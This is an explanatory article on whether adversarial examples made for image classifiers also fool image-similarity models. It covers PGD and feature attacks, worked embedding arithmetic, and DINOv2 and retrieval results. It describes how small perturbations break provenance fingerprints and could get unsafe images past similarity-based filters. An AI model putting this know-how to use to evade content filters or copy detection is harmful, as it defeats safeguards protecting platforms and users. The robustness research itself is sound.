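# Do adversarial examples made for image classifiers also fool image-similarity models?

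## Classifiers, similarity embeddings and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a computer-vision model makes a mistake. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck". A faint pattern of noise that a person would barely notice can change the assigned class. Similarity models instead take two images and return a number for how alike they are. It is less obvious whether an alteration computed against one kind of model also fools the other.

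Copy detection, image search and content filters all depend on similarity models, so it matters in practice whether adversarial examples fool them. For example, some photographs carry a signed record of their origin, which is lost when a platform re-encodes the file. A lookup service can restore the record by computing a fingerprint of the copy and searching a registry for the closest match. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) attacked the neural networks that compute such fingerprints. Changing each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 broke the match for all of their test images, on every learned fingerprint they attacked. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that filters for unsafe images can work by the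 same kind of lookup, so people who want to get such images through have a motive to attack the comparison.

Most of the literature on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than one hundred methods for just one kind of attack, computed on one classifier and used on another. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LipSim* that researchers had overlooked the weaknesses of similarity models for years. If classifier attacks carry over to similarity models, attackers can also use these methods against filters and copy detectors whose inner workings they have never seen.

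### Encoders, heads and embeddings

Classifiers and similarity models often share their largest component, the encoder. This network turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of typically several hundred numbers. A head is a small module on top of the encoder that performs one task. A classification head turns the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A similarity model may need no head, since it can compare two embeddings directly.

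The experiments repeatedly use CLIP, DINO, LPIPS and DreamSim. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption have nearby embeddings. It can label an image by finding which of several phrases ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a truck") has the closest embedding. DINO is an image encoder trained on images without captions or labels. LPIPS is a perceptual metric, a distance between images designed to match human judgments of similarity. It compares images using features from a classification network. DreamSim is a newer perceptual metric that combines the embeddings of several encoders, including CLIP and DINO.

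The usual way to compare two embeddings is the cosine distance. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, then

$$d(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \frac{\langle f(x_1), f(x_2)\rangle}{\|f(x_1)\|_2\,\|f(x_2)\|_2}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The cosine distance is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths, so a perturbation that only stretches or shrinks an embedding does not change it. Croce and colleagues take the square root of this distance, which makes it obey the triangle inequality without changing any ranking of images.

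### The two-alternative test

Researchers use a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test to check whether a perceptual metric matches human judgment. A person looks at a reference image and two candidates and picks the candidate that is more like the reference. The metric is correct on that triplet if it places the same candidate closer to the reference. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

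Most of the triplets come from two datasets. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced BAPPS, which contains about 484,000 human judgments on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The candidates are versions of the reference patch that have been blurred, shifted, compressed or made noisy, or that were produced by real software for tasks such as sharpening video and colouring photographs. The patches are small partly to keep people's attention on low-level appearance rather than on what the picture shows. NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim, uses whole synthetic images at high resolution, and its candidates differ from the reference in properties such as pose, perspective, foreground colour, the number of items and the shape of objects.

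Scores on NIGHTS and BAPPS are not comparable. People often disagree about BAPPS patches, so Zhang and colleagues score a metric by the share of people who agree with its choice. If four of five people prefer one candidate, a metric that picks it earns 80%. A human scores only 73.9% on average. In tests by Croce and colleagues, the same DINO encoder reaches 90.2% on NIGHTS and 71.5% on BAPPS, and much of that gap presumably comes from the patches and the people judging them.

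The test also lets attackers treat a similarity model as a classifier. Croce and colleagues use the metric's two similarity values as the scores for two classes, "first candidate" and "second candidate", so any attack on classifiers can be run on a similarity model without modification. Like Ghazanfari and colleagues, they alter only the reference image, because it enters both comparisons and represents the picture that an attacker would upload. The metric's robust accuracy is the share of triplets it still gets right under attack. A metric that had only become noisy would score around 50%, the same as guessing, so a robust accuracy near zero means that the attacker is choosing the answer.

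### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is the change $\delta$ that turns an image $x$ into $x + \delta$. Its size, measured by a norm, must stay within a budget, the largest change the experiment allows. The two common norms restrict the attacker in different ways.

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files normally store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which networks rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to four steps, so a red of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attacker can change all the values at once, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 of them.

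The l-2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can stay within an l-2 budget by changing many values slightly or a few values a lot. With a budget of 3, which Croce and colleagues use, an attacker could shift every value of a 224-by-224 image by about two of the 255 brightness steps, or push nine values from black to full brightness and leave the rest unchanged. On a 64-by-64 patch, which has fewer values, the same budget allows a shift of about seven steps in every value.

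Neither norm measures how visible a change is. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, measured its perturbations with LPIPS and found mean distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at l-infinity budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The paper does not call any of them imperceptible. Visibility matters when interpreting results about transfer because Wang and colleagues run their whole benchmark at 16/255, a much larger change than the 2 steps that were enough against the fingerprints.

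To find a damaging perturbation within the budget, most experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. The attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each colour value the direction that raises the loss.
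2. Move every value a small fixed amount in that direction.
3. Where a value has left the budget, bring it back to the edge.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$, correct answer $y$, model parameters $\theta$ and $\Pi$ for the third step,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

This is the l-infinity version; for an l-2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They could not rule out isolated points with higher loss, so withstanding PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced APGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, in 2020. It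 starts with large steps, and when the loss stops improving, it halves them and resumes from the best image so far. Experimenters therefore don't have to choose a step size themselves and risk picking one that makes a model look robust when it isn't.

The loss determines what an attack targets. A task-specific attack raises the loss of one head, such as a classifier's. A feature attack doesn't use a head and instead maximises the distance between the embeddings $f(x+\delta)$ and $f(x)$. The squared distance and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image, so a feature attack has to start from a random point inside the perturbation budget.

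Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each stage of training, the experimenter computes perturbations against the model as it then stands and trains on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as two nested problems,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

in which the attacker's search for the worst $\delta$ within the budget sits inside the usual search for good parameters. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network kept 46% accuracy against a strong PGD attack. The usual price is some accuracy on unaltered images.

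Adversarial training can start with an untrained network or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on new data. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune with far fewer parameters to learn. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 parameters to learn instead of 589,824.

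### What counts as fooled

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label from right to wrong, and Wang and colleagues count these changes. A similarity model does not output a label, so Ghazanfari and colleagues test it in three ways. They measure the distance between the altered image and its original, which should be near zero because the two look the same to a person. They check whether the answer in the two-alternative test changes. They also search a collection with the altered image to see whether its nearest neighbour is still the same picture.

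These measures can disagree because some of them depend on where other images lie in the embedding space. If the two candidates in a triplet are at distances of 0.30 and 0.31 from the reference, a tiny shift of the reference can flip the answer while barely increasing its distance from its own original. If the candidates are at 0.10 and 0.60, the reference can move much further without changing the answer. Nearest-neighbour results depend on how crowded the collection is. After a large shift, the right match may still rank first among a few hundred varied photographs but may not among thousands of near-identical product shots.

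Kazempourradi and colleagues found this sort of disagreement between two measures using ordinary edits, not adversarial ones. SSCD, a network built for copy detection, still ranked the original first for 97.9% of 6,000 partly edited images. But a working service also needs a threshold below which it reports no match, and when the edit covered a quarter of the picture, SSCD's score stayed above the threshold in only 33% of cases.

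Breaking the match between a copy and its original is far easier than making an unrelated image match a chosen target. With changes of 2 steps per colour value, the same team broke every match on DINOv2 (a successor to DINO) and on a version of CLIP. When they tried to forge matches with changes of 8 steps, they succeeded for 36% of images on DINOv2 and 5% on CLIP, but 97% on SSCD.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) lists nine image-quality indices side by side, including LPIPS, on the grounds that single indices can disagree on adversarial images and that an attacker can optimise against them too.

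### Three situations

An experiment on classifiers and similarity models can take one of three forms, and the results mean different things.

The same encoder can be used for classification, by passing its embeddings to a classification head, and for measuring image similarity, by computing the cosine distance between embeddings. An experimenter can compute a perturbation that changes the label and measure its effect on the distance, or compute one that changes the distance and check its effect on the label. If the head is fixed and its only input is the embedding, a perturbation that changes the label must also change the embedding. However, that change may be small, or in a direction that doesn't alter the image's similarity to other images.

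When the two networks are trained separately, the attacker computes the perturbation on one they have full access to, the surrogate, and tries it on the other, the victim. This is much less reliable, even when both networks do the same task. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic attack similar to PGD, computed on the classifier ResNet-50, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, the classifier VGG-16 on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%.

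In a direct attack on a similarity model, the attacker computes the perturbation from that model's own gradients, so the attack doesn't test whether perturbations transfer from another model or task. The attack on fingerprints at 2 steps was direct, and it broke every match on ISC21, the winning network of a 2021 copy-detection contest. When Kazempourradi and colleagues instead computed perturbations on three other similarity networks and allowed 8 steps, they broke 10% of the matches on ISC21. The two tests used slightly different match thresholds, but the gap is wide. A successful direct attack is evidence that a perceptual metric is fragile, but not that a classifier's adversarial examples would fool the metric.

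Cross-task transfer is the effect of a perturbation computed for one task on a model or head that does another. It can therefore occur only when the two tasks share an encoder or when they use separate networks. Fine-tuning can produce models that fall between these two cases. A similarity model made by adding a LoRA correction to an existing encoder is a different network, but it still contains all the original weights, so an attack on one is more likely to work on the other than if the networks were unrelated.

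## A worked example: one encoder used for labels and for similarity

When a single encoder serves both tasks, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how a changed label and a changed similarity can come apart. The example here is constructed: no trained network produced its numbers, and its embeddings have three coordinates instead of several hundred. Suppose an encoder turns a daytime photograph of a cat into

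$$z = (0.60,\ 0.50,\ 0.6245).$$

The first coordinate grows with how cat-like the picture is and the second with how dog-like it is. The third is positive for daytime scenes and negative for night scenes. (Real embeddings rarely have coordinates this easy to interpret.) The vector has length 1. A classification head uses the first coordinate as the "cat" score and the second as the "dog" score, and does not use the third. The "cat" score is higher by 0.10, so the label is "cat". We first assume the attacker can move the embedding directly, ignoring which pixel changes would do it.

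### The least movement that changes the label

The margin is $\langle w, z\rangle$, where $w = (1, -1, 0)$ is the difference between the weights for "cat" and those for "dog". Moving the embedding by $v$ changes the margin by $\langle w, v\rangle$, which can never exceed $\|w\|\,\|v\|$ in size. The label therefore cannot change unless

$$\|v\| \;\ge\; \frac{\langle w, z\rangle}{\|w\|} = \frac{0.10}{1.414} = 0.071.$$

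The shortest path to a label change is in the direction opposite to $w$. Subtracting 0.05 from the first coordinate and adding 0.05 to the second gives (0.55, 0.55, 0.6245), where the labels tie.

The cosine distance between that point and $z$ is only 0.0025, because moving an embedding of length 1 sideways by a short length $t$ produces a cosine distance of about $t^2/2$. A similarity model would rate the altered picture as practically identical to the original when the label is about to change. In this example, a changed label guarantees only that the cosine distance is at least 0.0025.

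A stronger attack might move the embedding to (0.20, 0.90, 0.387), where "dog" wins by 0.70 and the cosine distance from the original is 0.188. The third coordinate shrinks because embeddings in this example have length 1. Moving the embedding to (0.60, 0.50, -0.6245) instead, which turns day into night, gives a distance of 0.78 but leaves the label at "cat" with the same margin. The head gives the third coordinate a weight of zero, so changing that coordinate alone cannot change the label.

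*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its attack on the same ratio of margin to weight difference. Each rival class has its own ratio, and the class with the smallest ratio has the nearest boundary. This may not be the class with the second-highest score, because the ratio also depends on the weights. DeepFool changes the pixels, and the network is not a linear function of them, so the attack uses a linear approximation of the network at the current image, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2%, because the procedure often ends exactly on the boundary. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every colour value by the same amount.

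### The two-alternative test is also a linear classifier

Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the two candidates in a two-alternative test, scaled to length 1. The metric picks the candidate with the smaller cosine distance from the reference. Both distances contain the length of $z$ in the same place, so it cancels, and

$$d(z,a) < d(z,b) \iff \langle z,\ a-b\rangle > 0.$$

The test has the same form as the classification head, with $a - b$ in place of $w$. The smallest movement that changes the answer is again the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, and Ghazanfari and colleagues certify their robust metric within a radius of the same form. A search through a thousand stored images is likewise a linear classifier with a thousand classes. CLIP does the same computation when it labels a picture by the closest phrase, with text embeddings as the candidates, so labelling and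 judging similarity differ little in form.

The two tasks differ in the direction of their weights. If an attack moves the embedding a distance $t$ straight towards the label boundary, the similarity margin falls by $t\,\|a-b\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $a-b$. Three pairs of candidates show the range:

- The cat/dog pair consists of a cat-like picture at (0.8, 0.2, 0.566) and a dog-like one at (0.2, 0.8, 0.566).
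- The day/night pair is (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) and (0.5, 0.5, -0.707).
- The mixed pair consists of a cat-like picture in full daylight, (0.7, 0.1, 0.707), and a dog-like one in weaker light, (0.3, 0.9, 0.316).

| Embedding of the reference | Label | Cosine distance from $z$ | Cat/dog pair | Day/night pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.50, 0.6245), unaltered | cat | 0 | cat-like | day | cat-like |
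| (0.55, 0.55, 0.6245) | tied | 0.0025 | tied | day | cat-like |
| (0.20, 0.90, 0.387) | dog | 0.188 | dog-like | day | dog-like |
| (0.60, 0.50, -0.6245) | cat | 0.78 | cat-like | night | dog-like |

For the cat/dog pair, $a-b$ is (0.6, -0.6, 0), which is parallel to $w$. The two tasks share one boundary, so any movement that flips the label also flips the similarity answer. For the day/night pair, $a-b$ is (0, 0, 1.414), which is perpendicular to $w$, so even the strong label attack doesn't change the similarity answer. Changing it takes a movement of at least 0.62, nearly nine times as much as flipping the label takes. For the mixed pair, $a-b$ is about 30 degrees from $w$. The similarity answer flips if the attacker keeps moving towards "dog", but only after a movement of 0.099, about 40% more than it took to flip the label.

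So the same encoder can appear fully vulnerable or fully immune to cross-task transfer, depending on the triplets in the test. Classification doesn't require most of the properties that vary in NIGHTS, such as pose, so NIGHTS triplets may well resemble the day/night pair more than the cat/dog pair.

### From embeddings to pixels, and to a second encoder

A real attacker controls only the pixels, and cannot move the embedding wherever they like. A small perturbation $\delta$ to the pixels moves the embedding by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian. This matrix has a row for each coordinate of the embedding and a column for each colour value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which that coordinate changes with that colour value.

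This weakens the immunity of the day/night pair. Suppose the attacker has two separate pixel patterns of equal size. One lowers the first coordinate and raises the second at the same rate. The other does the same and also lowers the third coordinate at twice that rate. Both patterns reduce the label margin equally quickly, so an attack under an l-2 budget uses them in equal parts. The third coordinate then falls as fast as the first, although the attacker's loss doesn't include it. The label ties when the first and third coordinates have each lost 0.05. If the attacker pushes about twelve and a half times as far, and the approximation still holds, the third coordinate reaches zero and the day/night answer flips as well. With a shared encoder, a label attack can therefore damage similarity by accident, because some pixel patterns affect several coordinates at once.

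With two encoders, the attacker computes $\delta$ on the first, and the embedding of the second moves by

$$f_2(x+\delta) - f_2(x) \approx J_2\,\delta.$$

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) start from this expression in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. They measure transfer as the effect of the borrowed perturbation on the second model, divided by the effect of a direct attack on that model with the same budget. Transfer is high when both networks are sensitive to the same input directions, but it can be higher from one model to the other than in reverse. Suppose A is a classifier's encoder and B is a similarity model's. One unit of a striped pattern moves A by 10 and B by 8, one unit of a dotted pattern moves A by 1 and B by 10, and the two patterns push each embedding in perpendicular directions. A feature attack on A with a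 budget of 0.05 uses only stripes and moves B by 0.40, which is 80% of the 0.50 that a direct attack on B would achieve. A feature attack on B with the same budget uses only dots and moves A by 0.05, which is 10% of what a direct attack on A would achieve. An experimenter who tested transfer only from A to B, or only from B to A, would be wrong to assume the reverse was similar.

The corresponding formula for a task-specific attack comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. For an l-2 budget $\varepsilon$, the target's loss rises by about

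$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_{\text{target}}\|_2\,\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the pixel gradients of the two models' losses. The size of the gradient measures how fragile the target is against any attack, and the cosine how well the attacker's model stands in for it. A very fragile similarity metric could therefore suffer from a poorly aligned classifier attack that a sturdier one would withstand.

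Networks that agree on ordinary images are not necessarily aligned in this sense. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, measure a network's sensitivity to a small distortion as the length of $J\delta$. They note that networks whose embeddings arrange a set of images similarly can still differ sharply in which small distortions they are sensitive to. In an earlier experiment they describe, several models fitted a database of human image-quality ratings equally well, but the distortions that each model predicted would be most and least noticeable were quite different. Two perceptual metrics with the same score on a two-alternative test could likewise be vulnerable to different perturbations.

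Pixel perturbations can transfer between networks whose embeddings use different coordinates. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same output for every image, but from embeddings that differ by an invertible matrix. Every pixel perturbation therefore harms both networks equally. If the attacker instead takes a change in the first network's embedding and adds it to the second's, and the matrix is a random rotation, the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of its effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, where $H$ is the number of coordinates, or 3% for 768 coordinates.

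Identical labels do not imply identical similarities, though. A rotation preserves cosine distances, but other invertible matrices can change them. Suppose a second encoder matches the one in the example except that its third coordinate is ten times smaller. With the same head, it gives every image the same label as the first encoder does, but the change from day to night now produces a cosine distance of 0.013 instead of 0.78. Two classifiers that always assign the same labels, even under attack, could therefore make very different similarity models.

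### When the attacker stops

In the example, DeepFool would leave the embedding at about (0.549, 0.551, 0.6245). The label has changed to "dog", but the cosine distance is 0.0026 and the answer for the mixed pair is unchanged, so an experimenter would record no transfer. If the experimenter had instead run PGD on the same image, encoder and head, with a budget large enough to reach (0.20, 0.90, 0.387), the answer for the mixed pair would have flipped and the experimenter would have recorded transfer.

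Experiments on transfer between classifiers show the same effect. *TREND* (2020) reports that DeepFool's perturbations transfer less readily than PGD's, as do those from the attack introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) when it is set to stop at the boundary. That attack has a parameter, $\kappa$, that makes it continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. Raising $\kappa$ increased both transfer and the size of the perturbation. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), perturbations from the fast gradient method transferred 95% of the time, while those from a method that can find smaller perturbations transferred 17% of the time. Larger perturbations may also cause more errors simply because they are larger. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found a correlation above 0.8 between the l-2 size of perturbations and misclassification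 by the target, but this correlation cannot separate the effect of size from that of a well-chosen direction.

The number of iterations also affects how well an attack transfers. Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong class, long had a reputation for transferring badly. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes 2021 work that attributed much of this to experimenters stopping after a few iterations. For one pair of networks in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a targeted attack's success rate rose from 31.4% after 20 iterations to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate such attacks, recommends continuing until the success rate levels off.

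More attack steps do not always help an adversarial example fool other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), a plain iterative attack with a fixed budget did steadily worse against other networks as the number of iterations rose from 1 to 10. The paper attributes this to overfitting, with the extra steps exploiting details peculiar to the attacker's own model. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, kept the success rate high. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, pushed images towards the embedding of a chosen text and checked whether independent models recognised the target in them. On ordinary CLIP, the independent models were no more likely to recognise the target in images that had moved further towards the text. On encoders trained for robustness, movement towards the text correlated modestly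 with recognition (0.24 to 0.51). Pushing harder reliably moves the embedding under attack, but how far a separately trained encoder's embedding moves depends on $J_2\delta$.

A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Many papers count only images on which the attack fooled the first model. Among those images, DeepFool and PGD can both have a 100% success rate against that model while moving its embeddings to very different places. A paper should report the attack's stopping rule and perturbation budget alongside the transfer rate, and preferably how far the attack moved the first model's embeddings.

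### Where the linear picture fails

The minimum of 0.071 is exact for the step from embedding to label, because the head is linear. The step from pixels to embedding is nonlinear, so the Jacobian at the original image may be inaccurate by the time the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size. Demontis and colleagues expect their approximation to hold for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the function curves little. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that, on real networks, DeepFool's perturbations often don't meet the decision boundary at a right angle, as the smallest possible perturbation must. Repeated linear approximation therefore doesn't necessarily find the smallest perturbation.

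The arithmetic also says nothing about which embeddings an attacker can reach. Perhaps no picture within the budget has the embedding (0.60, 0.50, -0.6245).

The three-dimensional example is also misleading about angles. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. If $w$ and $a-b$ were unrelated in that way, nearly every triplet would behave like the day/night pair, and label attacks would affect similarity mainly through pixel patterns that move many coordinates together. But training shapes both directions, so the angle between them in a real encoder has to be measured, as in the experiments on DINOv2, where several heads share one encoder.

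## DINOv2: one perturbation tested on several tasks

The constructed example did not show how tasks are related in a real encoder. DINOv2 is a good encoder to test because many systems put different heads on the same public copy. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) kept DINOv2's weights fixed and trained two heads on PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. One head names the object in the picture, and the other assigns a class to every pixel, a task called segmentation. The team then computed perturbations using one head and tested the same altered images on both.

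DINOv2 is a vision transformer that cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. It outputs one vector for each square, called a patch token, and one for the whole image, called the class token. The main experiment used two sizes of the model, ViT-S with 21 million parameters and 384 numbers per token, and ViT-B with 85 million parameters and 768 numbers per token.

### A budget in decibels

Pulfer and colleagues set the size of the perturbation by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of image distortion:

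$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared change over all colour values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. They chose 40 dB, which makes the fraction 10,000 and the MSE about 6.5, so the typical change is about 2.6 steps out of 255. In a 224 by 224 image, that is an l-2 size of 3.9, somewhat above the budget of 3 that Croce and colleagues use. PSNR restricts only the average, so the attack also has a cap of 8 steps on any single value.

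Both heads still perform well on images with ordinary distortions. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered classification accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%, and turning the image on its side lowered it to 88.5%, even though rotation changes the pixels far more than the 40 dB limit allows. Large drops under attack therefore come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

### The feature attack step by step

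The team compared the two task-specific attacks with a feature attack, which they call task-agnostic. It works as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings of a set of training images and take their average, $\mu$.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from the embedding of the original image.
3. Subtract $\mu$ from the embedding of the current altered image, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two results.
4. Take a PGD step that lowers this cosine.
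5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 50 steps, then round the colour values to whole numbers and save the image as an ordinary file.

In symbols, the attacker minimises

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big).$$

Centring matters because some encoders give all their embeddings a large common part. Suppose two embeddings are (10, 1) and (10, -1), and the first coordinate is 10 for every image. Their cosine is 0.98, even though they are opposites in the only coordinate that varies. After centring, the cosine is -1. In practice, centring strengthened the attack only modestly. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, it lowered accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2 and from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

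The published listing starts from the unaltered image, where the gradient for a feature attack is zero. So perhaps rounding error, or a random start not shown in the listing, moves the image away from that point.

Feature attacks are older than DINOv2. *Headless Horseman* (2020) attacked shared encoders without information about the victim's head, its training data or even its number of classes. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported successful attacks on image retrieval with six pre-trained encoders, including DINO.

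### The classification attack spreads further than the segmentation attack

To compare attacks across tasks, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency as the share of a direct attack's damage that another attack achieves:

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{attack}} - P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{direct}} - P_{\text{clean}}},$$

where each $P$ is a score on the task. For segmentation, the score divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either covers, and averages this over the classes. On ViT-S the classification attack lowered it from 81.4 to 19.8, a loss of 61.6 points. The direct attack lowered it to 9.2, a loss of 72.2 points. The relative efficiency of the classification attack on segmentation is therefore 61.6/72.2, or 85%.

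| Attack | ViT-S, classification | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, classification | ViT-B, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Classification | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) | 0.0 (100%) | 14.1 (93%) |
| Segmentation | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) | 43.9 (55%) | 8.9 (100%) |
| Feature, class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) | 11.8 (88%) | 23.5 (80%) |
| Feature, patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) | 0.0 (100%) | 7.5 (102%) |
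| Feature, both | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) | 2.1 (98%) | 11.8 (96%) |

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks have limited reach beyond their own task, citing the segmentation attack, which removed only a little over half of the classification accuracy. The classification attack doesn't fit that conclusion, since it did 85% of the direct attack's damage to segmentation on ViT-S and 93% on ViT-B. On ViT-B it also hurt segmentation more than the feature attack on the class token did. Gaps of two or three points in the table mean little, because the paper elsewhere gives 11.8 instead of 9.2 for what appears to be the same segmentation attack. The difference in transfer between the two task-specific attacks is much larger and appears on both encoders.

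The paper's example images suggest a reason. In four of the six, the classification attack left the objects' outlines almost unchanged and altered only the class predicted inside them. A perfectly outlined bus labeled "train" still counts as an error in the segmentation score, so an attack can lower that score sharply by changing only the label. By contrast, the segmentation attack failed to change the classification label in three of the six images. It probably uses some of its perturbation budget on boundaries and background, which matter little for classifying the main object.

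Segmentation is thus partly a classification task with the same 20 classes, so the two heads are probably more like the cat/dog pair in the constructed example than the day/night pair. NIGHTS triplets may be more like the day/night pair, so the 85% may overstate how much a classification attack would affect a similarity model.

The distance that the class token moves also poorly predicts how much classification accuracy falls. On ViT-S, the feature attack on the class token moved it to a cosine of -0.8 with its original and left 7.5% accuracy in one run. The attack on the patch tokens moved the class token less, to a cosine of -0.3, but left 0.1% accuracy. The classification head may also use the patch tokens, which would explain some of the difference. But a system that compared class tokens would measure a larger change from the first attack, even though the second reduced accuracy more.

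### Retrieval under the feature attack

The paper's closest task to measuring image similarity is image retrieval, which ranks a collection of images by their similarity to a query image. Pulfer and colleagues used photographs of Oxford buildings and scored the rankings by mean average precision (mAP), which is 100 when all true matches rank above all other images.

On the easy version of this test, the feature attack lowered the score of ViT-S from 82.1 to 0.6, ViT-B from 85.7 to 1.6, and the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion parameters, from 85.2 to 7.4. However, Pulfer and colleagues write that resizing or flipping an image can undo these perturbations, so the scores apply to attacked images that reach the encoder unchanged.

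The feature attack minimises similarity to the original embedding, and retrieval ranks images by similarity between embeddings, so this is close to a direct attack on retrieval. It shows that similarity judgments based on DINOv2 are easy to break, but not that a classifier's adversarial examples would break them. Pulfer and colleagues do not report how their classification attack affects retrieval, which would answer the question most directly.

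### Classifier attacks on retrieval with older encoders

Two earlier papers did test classifier attacks on retrieval with a shared encoder. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 to classify either pedestrians in camera images (the Market-1501 dataset) or species of birds (CUB-200-2011). They then ranked images by the cosine similarity of the encoder's embeddings. The people and birds in the retrieval test did not appear in training. To attack a query, the team computed the head's prediction, treated it as correct, and lowered its probability. They compared this with a feature attack that minimises

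$$\left\|\frac{f(x+\delta)}{\|f(x+\delta)\|_2} + \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|_2}\right\|_2^2 .$$

This expression equals two plus twice the cosine similarity between the embeddings, so the objective differs from that of Pulfer and colleagues only in the centring.

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) also used ResNet-50 and Market-1501, but altered the images in the collection instead of the query. Its direct attack increased the distance between each altered image and the queries showing the same person.

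The relative efficiencies below come from applying Pulfer and colleagues' formula to the results of both papers. Every row uses an iterative classifier attack similar to PGD, and the perturbation budget is in units of 1/255.

| Test | Budget | mAP, no attack | mAP, classifier attack | mAP, feature or direct attack | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, pedestrians | 8 | 70.3 | 18.6 | 7.8 | 83% |
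| Zheng and colleagues, birds | 8 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 81% |
| Zheng and colleagues, pedestrians, stronger retrieval model | 8 | 77.1 | 58.6 | 41.0 | 51% |
| Bai and colleagues, pedestrians | 5 | 77.5 | 52.9 | 0.4 | 32% |

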